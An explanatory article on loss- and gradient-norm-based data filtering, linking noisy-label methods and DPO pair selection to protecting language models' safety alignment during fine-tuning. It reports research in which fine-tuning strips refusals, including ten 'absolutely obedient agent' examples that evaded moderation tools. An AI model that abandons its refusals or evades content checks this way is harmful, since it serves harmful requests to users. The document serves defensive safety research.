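# Loss-based data filtering for AI safety and the examples it discards

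## How training loss and gradients are used to filter data

Loss-based data filtering is a way of choosing which examples a language model trains on. A developer runs each candidate example through the model, computes how poorly the model predicted the recorded answer, and drops the examples that score worst. The idea comes from older work on datasets with wrong labels. Researchers have recently proposed it as a safety measure too, to adapt a model to new tasks without weakening its refusals of harmful requests.

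Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to a particular job. It can weaken a model's safety alignment, the training developers do before release to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as they intend. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether that alignment survives a customer's fine-tuning. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and then gave the models 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5. After Alpaca, the share of replies with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Deliberately training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples did far more damage,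 raising its share from 1.8% to 88.8%. Unlike a saboteur, though, a well-meaning customer doesn't expect fine-tuning to weaken alignment and has no particular reason to check whether it has.

Training on data with no harmful content goes by the name of benign fine-tuning, and it still weakens newer models. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on just 100 Alpaca examples and saw its attack success rate go from 6.2% to 75.4%. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully:

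$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful requests that get an unsafe reply}}{\text{harmful requests tested}}$$

A second model usually does the judging, and both the judge and the test set vary from paper to paper, so percentages from different papers are not directly comparable. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as judge on the test set from the 2023 study. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used the classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B on 520 requests from a different set, AdvBench.

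The 75.4% figure is easy to overinterpret because the training damaged more than the model's refusals. It went over the 100 examples five times and updated every parameter, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. When Guo and colleagues switched to LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, 100 examples left the attack success rate at 2.4%, lower than where it started. With 5,000 examples, the rate rose to 44.8% even under LoRA. Qi and colleagues had already found that larger learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened safety more. The training method clearly matters a great deal, but the effect keeps appearing, and *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports it for models that take sound as input.

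Researchers don't agree on what causes the damage. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into two groups. The first group concerns the model, whose alignment may reach only the first few tokens of a reply, sit in a sparse set of parameters, or weaken as the model reverts towards its original training. The second concerns the fine-tuning data, either its similarity to the alignment data or particular features of its content. A filter could help in either case, as long as some examples do more damage than others.

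Inspecting the text of training examples is a poor way to find the damaging ones. Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over 100 plainly harmful examples, and no tool flagged more than 27% of the answers or 17% of the instructions. Their GPT-4 judge flagged all 100, but neither it nor any other tool they tried flagged ten examples that trained the model to play an "absolutely obedient agent". After training on those ten, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave worst-grade replies to as many as 87.3% of harmful requests. Inspection also means going through customers' private data. Benign datasets contain nothing toxic to find, and *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard toxicity filters target clearly harmful text, not innocent text that happens to weaken refusals. Filtering by loss avoids these problems. Nobody has to read the examples, and training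 computes the loss anyway.

### Loss, gradient and gradient norm

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a raw score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token in the training example. If the model was sure of the right token the loss is near zero, and if it thought the token nearly impossible the loss is large. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to an instruction $x$, the usual loss is the average, as Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, define it:

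$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The gradient of this loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter changes. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient. One example's gradient therefore has a direction (which parameters should go up or down, and in what proportion) and a length. The length is the gradient norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

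$$G = \lVert \nabla_\theta L \rVert$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters.

In a language model, the gradient of the token loss with respect to the output scores is the prediction minus the target. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) gives this standard result as a derivative with respect to each score $z_k$, which is $p_k - 1$ for the recorded token and $p_k$ for every other token.

Take a model that chooses between only two tokens. If the right one has probability 0.9, the loss is $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$. The gradient on the two outputs is $(-0.1, 0.1)$, with norm $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.14$. At other probabilities:

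| Probability of the right token | Loss | Norm of the gradient on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 1.27 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.40 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1.41 |

Loss has no upper limit, but the norm of its gradient with respect to the model's outputs does. Each predicted probability can miss its target by at most 1, so with two options the norm can't exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. When the probability of the labeled option falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss doubles but the norm grows by only 1%.

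For a single token with two options, loss and gradient norm put examples in the same order. They can disagree once an answer has several tokens. Suppose answer A has three tokens at probability 0.9 and one at 0.0001, while all four tokens of answer B are at 0.2. A has the higher average loss, 2.38 against 1.61, so a loss threshold would drop A first. B has the larger average gradient norm on the outputs, 1.13 against 0.46, so a threshold on this norm would drop B first. With a real vocabulary, the scores can also disagree because the norm depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong tokens. A right token at 0.1 always has a loss of 2.3, but the norm is 1.27 if one wrong token has the other 0.9 and only 0.95 if nine wrong tokens share it equally.

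The filters measure the gradient on the parameters, which the chain rule relates to the gradient on the outputs. The parameter gradient is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's error times the gradient of that output's score. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) shows that if those score gradients are roughly at right angles to each other and similar in size, the length of the error vector approximates the full gradient norm fairly well. In the paper's experiments, the approximation became accurate after a few epochs, or passes over the data. Those experiments used image classifiers on small datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and the image results do not establish whether the approximation holds at that scale.

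Paul and colleagues prove that removing one example from a training step changes the rate at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient norm. An example with a tiny gradient therefore has little effect on that step. The bound covers only one step, and a large gradient does not guarantee a large effect, because large gradients can cancel each other. The bound also does not show whether an example's influence is good or bad. Paul and colleagues used their scores mainly to discard low-scoring examples, reasoning that the model learns most from high-scoring ones.

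An example's gradient norm takes more compute to calculate than its loss. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) notes that the error-vector score needs only predictions already logged during training, while the gradient norm takes an extra forward and backward pass for each example. Bach and colleagues drop high-gradient examples to protect alignment, and this selection lengthened an epoch on a 7-billion-parameter model from 14.4 minutes to 21.6.

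### Why short answers get large norms

A gradient norm also depends on something that has nothing to do with errors or safety, namely how long the answer is. The loss of an example is an average over tokens, so its gradient is an average of token gradients $g_1, \dots, g_T$. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If every token gradient has norm 1 and all of them are orthogonal (at right angles to each other), then

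$$\left\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \right\rVert = \frac{\sqrt{T}}{T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

That comes to 0.5 for an answer of 4 tokens and 0.1 for one of 100. The short answer scores five times as high because the token losses are averaged, even though every token in both answers was equally hard for the model to predict. If a developer summed the losses instead, the norms would be 2 and 10, and the long answers would look like the outliers.

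Real token gradients are not orthogonal, because the tokens of one answer are about the same thing. Xia and colleagues model each token gradient as a direction shared by the whole answer plus independent random noise. Averaging shrinks the noise but not the shared part, so the norm falls with answer length but levels off above zero. If each token gradient has norm 1 and a tenth of its squared norm is shared, the average has norm 0.57 at 4 tokens and 0.33 at 100, a much smaller gap than the fivefold one for orthogonal gradients. Xia and colleagues have some doubts about this model, since the noise in neighbouring tokens is surely related as well.

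The measurements fit this gentler decline. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) found that the norm falls roughly as $1/\log T$, so the norm at 4 tokens is about 3.3 times the norm at 100. *Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) tracked a Llama-2 model through fine-tuning and found a consistent negative correlation between norm and answer length. *LearnAlign* (2025) reports the same bias in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored attempts.

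Short answers tend to have larger gradient norms, which can bias data selection. Xia and colleagues selected training examples whose gradients resembled those of a target task. When they didn't normalize the gradients, the method mostly picked short answers. For one target, the selected answers averaged 11.3 tokens, compared with 105.4 in a random sample. On two of the three target tasks, the resulting model did slightly worse than one trained on random data. Dividing each gradient by its norm fixed most of this. A filter that drops examples with large gradient norms has the opposite bias and will tend to discard short answers.

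Answer length explains only part of the variation in gradient norm, however. Bach and colleagues sorted 10,000 Dolly examples by gradient norm. The group with the largest norms averaged 11.5 answer tokens and a norm of 16.8, and the group with the smallest averaged 201.7 tokens and a norm of 1.35. The square-root rule would predict roughly a fourfold gap in norm between answers of those lengths, but the actual gap is twelvefold. The short answers also had about three times the loss per token, so they were harder for the model to predict.

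### What a filter measures and what it does

A content filter examines the text, either directly or with another model. A loss-based filter uses only size, meaning the loss or the gradient norm. A directional filter compares an example's gradient with the gradients of known unsafe answers and drops the example if they point the same way. Size and directional filters can drop different examples. For example, in a model with two parameters where unsafe answers have the gradient $(1, 0)$, a size filter would drop an example with gradient $(0, 10)$, which is large but at right angles to the unsafe direction, and keep one with gradient $(0.1, 0)$, which is small but points in exactly the unsafe direction. A directional filter would do the reverse. The method of Li and colleagues compares the model's internal activations on an example with its activations on refusals and on harmful answers. It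 needs no gradients and does not fit neatly into any of these groups.

Filtering methods also differ in what they do with an example that fails the test. The harshest option is to delete it, so that it never affects the model. Self-paced learning postpones it instead. Training starts with low-loss examples and adds harder ones as the threshold rises, by which time their loss may have fallen. A developer can also keep the example and multiply its gradient by some factor.

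Reweighting is closer to deletion than it may look. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) shows that any differentiable loss on a token acts like cross-entropy towards some target distribution, which equals the model's prediction minus the gradient on the outputs. Put a weight $w$ on an ordinary example and the target becomes

$$Q = (1 - w)\,p + w\,y$$

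where $p$ is the model's current prediction and $y$ is the recorded answer. At full weight the model trains towards the recorded answer. With a weight of 0.1, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 gets a target of only about 0.11. At zero the target is whatever the model already predicts, and the example teaches it nothing, which is deletion.

Weights can also favour hard examples. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) analyses focal loss, which multiplies the cross-entropy gradient by a factor that depends on the probability of the correct token. When its parameter $\gamma$ is 2, a common setting, the factor is about 0.03 for a token at probability 0.9 and 1.07 for a token at 0.01. This is nearly the reverse of a loss-based filter, because it shrinks the gradient from tokens the model already predicts well.

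Gradient clipping limits a gradient's norm without changing its direction. With a limit of 1, a gradient of norm 10 is scaled down to a tenth of its size. Most training code clips the combined gradient of a whole batch, so one example with a very large gradient can still dominate the direction of the step. Bach and colleagues found that clipping protected a model's alignment much less than deleting examples did, which suggests that gradient size alone doesn't cause the damage.

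Researchers hold four views on high-loss examples. Some think these are mostly errors, so dropping them cleans the data. Others think they are correct examples that undo a model's safety training, or rare cases that the model needs to see. The fourth view is that the size of a gradient doesn't matter, because its direction determines its effect on safety. The views differ on what the filters remove from language-model data, why safety scores improve afterwards, and whether harmful examples can have low enough loss and small enough gradients to pass the filters.

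## The view that high-loss examples are mostly errors

The idea that high loss indicates an error comes from image classification, where many datasets contain wrong labels because web searches or hurried crowdworkers supplied them. If a network has trained on thousands of cat photos and still assigns a tiny probability to the label on one of them, there's a fair chance the label is wrong. Methods that use the small-loss criterion therefore treat low-loss examples as correctly labelled, train on those, and drop the rest.

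Wrong labels tend to have higher loss than correct ones early in training, before the network memorises them. A large network can eventually memorise any label, and after that its loss is low on everything. Suppose 100 cat photos look much alike, with 80 labelled "cat" and 20 labelled "dog". A network that can't yet tell the photos apart has to make roughly the same prediction for all of them, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is 80% cat. The correct labels then have a loss of $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ and the wrong ones a loss of $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$. That gap closes only as the network memorises the 20 mislabelled photos one by one.

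In *Co-teaching*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) deliberately corrupted the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained an ordinary network on them. Its accuracy on clean test images rose to a high level in the early epochs, then fell as the network fit the wrong labels. Loss can therefore separate correct labels from wrong ones early in training, so filtering should happen before the network fits the errors.

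### Co-teaching

The method of Han and colleagues, Co-teaching, works like this:

1. Start two networks with the same architecture but different random parameters.
2. Take a batch of 128 images. Each network computes its loss on every image and picks the fraction $R$ with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its parameters on the images that the other network picked.
4. Repeat with new batches, lowering $R$ over the first ten epochs.

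At epoch $e$ the fraction is

$$R(e) = 1 - \varepsilon \min\left(\frac{e}{10}, 1\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels, which Han and colleagues assume they know. With 45% wrong labels, each network ignores 22.5% of the batch at epoch 5 and 45% from epoch 10 onwards. Training on nearly everything at the start is safe because the networks haven't begun to memorise.

A single network that picks its own training images tends to reinforce its mistakes, because training on a mislabelled image lowers the loss on that image and makes the network more likely to pick it again. Using two networks with different starting points helps because they make partly different mistakes, so each can screen out some of the other's.

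Han and colleagues corrupted the labels of standard image datasets in two ways, either spreading the wrong labels evenly over the other classes or giving all the mislabeled images in a class the same wrong label. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten epochs. MentorNet is an earlier method that also selects low-loss images but trains only one network on them.

| Wrong labels | No filter | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
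|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread evenly | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread evenly | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, to one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

These were big improvements for 2018, at least when the labels were very noisy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the gain under 45% noise shrank to about three points, from 32.0% to 34.8%. In the mildest case on CIFAR-10, a method that drops no examples reached 84.6% and beat Co-teaching. That method estimates how often each class is mistaken for each other class and corrects the predictions accordingly.

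Han and colleagues also varied how much of each batch to drop. On MNIST with 45% wrong labels, dropping 45% gave 87.6% accuracy and dropping 56% gave 97.9%, even though the higher rate must have discarded at least a fifth of the correct images. Dropping 68% reduced accuracy to 69.5%. Deleting correct data does relatively little harm on MNIST, since most digits have plenty of near-duplicates, but the same excess could do far more harm where correct examples are rare.

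### When correct labels have lower loss

In *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, Gui, Wang and Tian (2021) prove a sufficient condition for the criterion to work. They assume that an example whose true class is $i$ gets the recorded label $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, which depends only on the true class, so a blurry husky photo is no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one.

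The network with the lowest expected loss on such data reproduces the label frequencies, as in the cat example. Shown an image of class $i$, it gives label $j$ the probability $q_{ij}$, so an image of class $i$ with recorded label $j$ has the loss $-\ln q_{ij}$. Now compare two images that both carry the label $j$, one correctly and one really of class $i$. Their losses are $-\ln q_{jj}$ and $-\ln q_{ij}$, so the correct one has the lower loss whenever $q_{jj} > q_{ij}$. The full condition in the theorem is

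$$q_{ii} > q_{ij} \quad \text{and} \quad q_{ii} > q_{ji} \quad \text{for every } j \neq i$$

The correct label must be the most common label within each class, and no other class may receive that label at a higher rate.

The theorem compares only examples with the same recorded label, and this restriction has teeth. Take an invented dataset of dogs and wolves. Annotators label 40% of malamutes correctly and call 30% huskies and 30% wolves. They label 55% of huskies correctly and call the other 45% wolves. They always get wolves right. The condition holds, and the losses come out as follows:

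| True class | Recorded as malamute | Recorded as husky | Recorded as wolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | 0.92 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Husky | – | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Wolf | – | – | 0 |

In every column, the correct label has the lowest loss. But a correctly labelled malamute (0.92) has a higher loss than a husky mislabelled as a wolf (0.80), so a single threshold for the whole dataset would delete the correctly labelled malamutes before the mislabelled huskies.

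The theorem also doesn't cover the early phase of training, where the window is. It describes the ideal network for unlimited noisy data, and Gui and colleagues extend it only to networks whose predictions are close to that network's. For the early phase, they cite separate proofs by other researchers, which cover much simpler models, such as a network with one hidden layer on data that falls into clusters.

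The criterion can fail badly when the condition doesn't hold. Suppose 60% of the examples in each class get the label of one other class. By the same formula, the wrong labels have a loss of 0.51 and the correct ones 0.92, so a loss-based filter would keep the wrong labels and discard the correct ones. Gui and colleagues tried flip rates of 50% and 60% on CIFAR-10, and mislabeled examples sometimes had lower losses than correctly labeled ones. A high loss means that a label disagrees with the pattern in the data, so when most examples of a class are mislabeled in the same way, the correct labels look like outliers.

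Gui and colleagues suggest improving the filter by ranking examples separately within each recorded label and by using each example's average loss over all epochs so far instead of its loss in a single epoch. Stochastic training makes an example's loss vary from epoch to epoch, so a correctly labeled example can look mislabeled in any one epoch. In a randomly chosen pair of one correctly labeled and one mislabeled example, the single-epoch losses fluctuated heavily, but the running average stayed lower for the correctly labeled one.

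Averaging losses helped most under extreme noise. On CIFAR-100 with about four fifths of the labels wrong, 33% of the examples Co-teaching selected had correct labels, compared with 65% of those selected using averaged losses. Ranking within each label added little there but helped when only some classes had errors. With 40% noise between similar CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, it raised the share of selected examples with correct labels from 92.0% to 95.0%.

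The best evidence for the approach comes from WebVision, a set of images collected by web search in which roughly 20% of the labels are wrong. On its first 50 classes, ordinary training reached 58.2% accuracy, Co-teaching 63.6% and the repaired criterion 65.6%. The label errors occurred naturally, so the small-loss criterion also helps when the noise isn't artificial.

Co-teaching doesn't help with every kind of real label noise. *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough* (Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues, 2024) applied it to 249,093 images from sewer inspections, where one image can show several defects. The labels are noisy because operators disagree about what counts as a defect and because some reported defects aren't visible in the image. Eight experts relabelled 6,131 test images to provide a clean standard. The model's mean average precision was 56.0 out of 100 without a filter and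 55.7 with Co-teaching. The filter didn't help, though the difference is too small to show that it did harm.

To find out why, they turned to 2,100 aerial photos of land use and flipped 20% of the labels in two different ways:

| Training on the aerial photos | Random flips | Flips that keep class sizes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49.0 | 40.1 |
| Co-teaching | 72.8 | 41.9 |
| Only the correct labels | 79.9 | 78.5 |

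Co-teaching undid most of the damage from random label flips but almost none from the more realistic noise, which removes some true labels and adds the same number of false ones. The bottom row shows that a perfect filter would have worked well, so the problem was not a shortage of good data but co-teaching's inability to find the errors. As it dropped more labels, the correct share of those remaining rose from 80% but levelled off just below 85%, after which further filtering only shrank the dataset.

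Gui and colleagues' condition probably explains this. Only about a fifth of the possible labels in these photos are positive ("this image contains cars"), so to reach 20% wrong labels while keeping class sizes fixed, the realistic noise has to remove half of the true positives. An image with cars is then as likely to lack the label as to have it, so the correct label is no longer the most common one. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the ideal network would give such an image a loss of 0.69 whether its label was right or wrong. Random flips leave 80% of the positives intact, which satisfies the condition. Co-teaching did still gain 4.2 points in a single run on a larger set of forest images with the same kind of realistic noise.

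### Self-paced learning

Self-paced learning uses the same test, loss against a threshold, but derives it from an optimisation problem. Give each example $i$ a switch $v_i$ that is either 0 or 1, and choose the parameters $\theta$ and the switches together to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \,(l_i(\theta) - \lambda)$$

where $l_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold. Azizpour and Carlsson (2014), in *Self-tuned Visual Subclass Learning with Shared Samples An Incremental Approach*, use this form, with an extra term that keeps the parameters small.

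Hold the parameters fixed for a moment. Each example now contributes $l_i - \lambda$ if its switch is on and nothing if it is off. Switching it on lowers the total only if $l_i < \lambda$, so the best choice keeps the examples with loss below $\lambda$ and drops the others. With the switches at their best setting, each example contributes the smaller of $l_i - \lambda$ and 0, and the whole sum becomes

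$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(l_i - \lambda,\, 0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(l_i, \lambda) - n\lambda$$

The last term doesn't depend on the parameters, so minimising the original sum is the same as training on a loss capped at $\lambda$. For example, if the losses are 0.2, 0.7 and 2.3 and $\lambda = 1$, the third example is switched off and the original sum is $-0.8 - 0.3 = -1.1$. The capped losses add up to $0.2 + 0.7 + 1 = 1.9$, and subtracting $3\lambda$ also gives $-1.1$. The capped loss is flat above $\lambda$, so an example there has zero gradient and no effect on the parameters. Azizpour and Carlsson note the same equivalence for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, where the capped loss is called ramp loss.

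In practice, training alternates between updating the parameters on the examples that are switched on and recomputing the switches from the new losses.

Unlike the threshold in an ordinary loss-based filter, $\lambda$ rises during training, so the example with a loss of 2.3 is included later. In the original method of Kumar and colleagues, as Azizpour and Carlsson describe it, training gradually takes in all the examples. Once $\lambda$ exceeds every loss, the cap no longer excludes anything, and training includes the mislabelled examples as well as the hard ones.

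A deleting filter scores each example once, before training, and never readmits what it drops. Self-paced learning raises its loss threshold as training goes on, so it admits harder examples later. Its good results therefore aren't evidence that permanent deletion is harmless. If anything, the method is based on the assumption that hard examples are worth learning eventually. Co-teaching is between the two, because it drops more as training goes on but retests every image in every epoch, so an image it skips at epoch 12 can return at epoch 13.

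Machine learning researchers don't agree that high-loss examples should get less weight. In *A Mathematical Foundation for Robust Machine Learning based on Bias-Variance Trade-off*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) discuss both self-paced learning, which favors easy examples, and AdaBoost, which gives more weight to the examples its previous model got wrong. They also assume that every noisy example is very hard to learn. Even if that's true, it doesn't mean that every hard example is noisy, and the case for deleting hard examples depends on most of them being noisy.

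### Dropping difficult preference pairs

Research on alignment data has tested that point fairly directly. Developers often align a model with preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model $\pi$ on such pairs, measuring its changes against a frozen copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before this stage:

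$$L = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \beta \left( \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a scaling constant, and $\Delta$ is positive if training has favoured the preferred answer more than the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 at $\Delta = 2$, 0.69 at zero and 2.13 at $\Delta = -2$. A high loss therefore means that the model ranks the two answers the wrong way round. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model assigns the preferred answer a low probability.

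*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes dropping the high-loss pairs. Its method, Selective DPO, splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model on each half, and scores every pair with the model that has not trained on it, which avoids the memorisation problem. It does this three times with new splits and averages each pair's scores. It then trains the final model on the lowest-loss half of the pairs, from easy to hard.

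The gains on chat tests were large. Gao and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and measured how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Part of this gain reflects longer answers, which the judge tends to favour, but the length-corrected win rate also rose, from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama. The easy half worked about as well when shuffled. One caution is that Gao and colleagues chose the 50% cut after earlier experiments on the same 805 prompts, though with a different judge.

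Gao and colleagues argue that the dropped pairs were hard, not wrong. When they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of a smaller dataset, performance fell just as it had with the original labels. If nearly all of those pairs had been backwards, the swap should have corrected them. This result doesn't rule out a large minority of errors, because the swap also mislabels every pair that was right. They also used a separate reward model to correct suspicious labels in UltraFeedback, which raised the win rates by less than a point.

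The comparison of model sizes is more convincing. On the smaller dataset, the best share of pairs to keep grew from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Model size doesn't affect whether a label is backwards, so at least some of the pairs that hurt the small model must have been correct but too difficult for it.

Gao and colleagues also print nine pairs. The three around the 60th percentile of loss, where performance starts to drop, all have correct labels. One asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012, and another for a translation from Japanese into Filipino. They judge two of the three hardest pairs, at the very top of the loss range, to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation, but the "preferred" answer drifts into text like a travel brochure's, while the rejected one adds the punctuation. Nine pairs are a small sample,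 but they suggest that errors are concentrated at the highest losses, and a filter that deletes half the data removes far more than those errors.

Deleting the difficult pairs lowered scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Mistral-7B scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop partly to the missing mathematical pairs and partly to format, since the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the test counts as wrong. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored lower with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO, by between 1 and 6 points.

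Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest $\Delta$, which are the pairs with the highest DPO loss under an already aligned model. They reason that a small $\Delta$ produces a large gradient and therefore a strong training signal. On UltraFeedback, training on these pairs gave a win rate of 19.5%, compared with 16.8% for the full dataset, 17.5% for a random tenth and 15.7% for a tenth chosen by their version of Selective DPO. High-loss pairs also outperformed all three alternatives on the other three datasets.

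This result would be hard to get if the high-loss pairs were mostly errors. But it doesn't clearly refute Gao and colleagues, who keep half of the data and also report that keeping only the very easiest pairs works poorly. Qi, Xu and Jin also may not have reproduced Gao and colleagues' method faithfully. They describe it as ranking pairs by "policy margin and reward-model uncertainty", but Gao and colleagues use held-out loss.

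Unlike the original, their paper includes a result on safety. They trained reward models, which score answers for use in later training, and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. On the safety questions, reward models trained on the high-loss tenth of each of the four datasets beat those trained on the full dataset. With the Skywork dataset, for example, they scored 84.5% against 80.1%. Gao and colleagues measured chat quality and general skills, so their gains don't show whether the filtered models are better at refusing harmful requests.

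In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reran Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and the results varied widely. With Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, the win rate rose from 16.8% to 30.4%, but the length-corrected score slipped from 9.4% to 8.9%. On the smaller dataset, the win rate fell from 12.2% to 5.2%. With an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, it fell from 20.3% to 1.1%. A score that low looks more like the result of a failed training run than a fair measure of the filter, but it does suggest that the method is fragile.

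Pang and colleagues define a difficult pair as one whose two answers have similar ratings, not one with high loss. They explain the damage these pairs do by noting that when two answers are nearly the same, DPO can lower the probability of both, including the one it should promote. That would be a fault of the training objective, and the preferred answer could still be good. They therefore train with DPO on the pairs with larger rating gaps, then use ordinary fine-tuning on only the preferred answers from the 7,387 pairs with the closest ratings.

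With Llama-3-8B, running DPO and then fine-tuning on the close calls reached a win rate of 36.7% and a length-corrected score of 14.4%, both better than Selective DPO. In a tighter comparison, Pang and colleagues ran the same DPO stage with and without the later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning clearly improved the length-corrected score and lowered the raw win rate only slightly, so deleting those pairs would have discarded useful answers. The method works only within narrow limits, though. When half of the dataset was moved from DPO to ordinary fine-tuning, the win rate dropped to 2.6%, and even the best version scored below plain DPO on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark.

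## The view that high-gradient examples undo safety training

Bach and colleagues think a high-gradient example can have a correct answer and still damage the model, because of what the model has to unlearn to give that answer. They don't think such examples are mostly errors. An aligned chat model asked for the capital of Australia will probably write a sentence or two. If the recorded answer is the single word "Canberra", it differs from the model's usual reply, and the gradient is large. They hypothesise that such differences mark the places where alignment changed the model's behaviour. Training on these examples would push the model back towards how it behaved before alignment, when it had not yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

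A large gradient shows that the aligned model's predictions differ from the target, but alignment is only one possible reason. The model may never have learned the relevant fact, in which case the pretrained model's predictions would differ just as much and there would be no alignment to undo. The gradient norm is computed from the aligned model alone, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Bach and colleagues rely on two earlier ideas, elasticity and the safety basin, to link large gradients to alignment.

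### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) use "elasticity" to mean the tendency of an aligned model to return to its pretrained behaviour after further training on far less data than the alignment took. They treat a language model as a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can also encode it in few bits, so a low loss on a dataset means the model compresses it well. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it does best overall by fitting the largest datasets most closely.

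Their main theorem concerns a large dataset (pretraining), a much smaller one (alignment) and a still smaller third one that disturbs the model. As the third dataset grows, the model's fit to both of the others gets worse, but the fit to the alignment data worsens far more. Up to a constant factor, the damage is inversely proportional to size:

$$|D_{\text{pre}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{align}}$$

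Here $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and $\Delta$ is the increase in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions and that dataset. KL divergence measures how different two sets of predictions are, and is zero when they match. If the pretraining set is 1,000 times the size of the alignment set, the model drifts about 1,000 times as far from the alignment data as from the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both and the softer one does nearly all the stretching.

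The theorem assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together, whereas in real fine-tuning the model no longer trains on the pretraining data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which Ji and colleagues name as their main theoretical limitation. The theorem covers whole datasets, so it doesn't predict that one training example will trigger more reversion than another.

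"Language Models Resist Alignment" reports experiments that trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models did revert toward unsafe behaviour. Those with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline then levelled off. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second batch of data was unsafe by design, so it's not very surprising that it made the models less safe.

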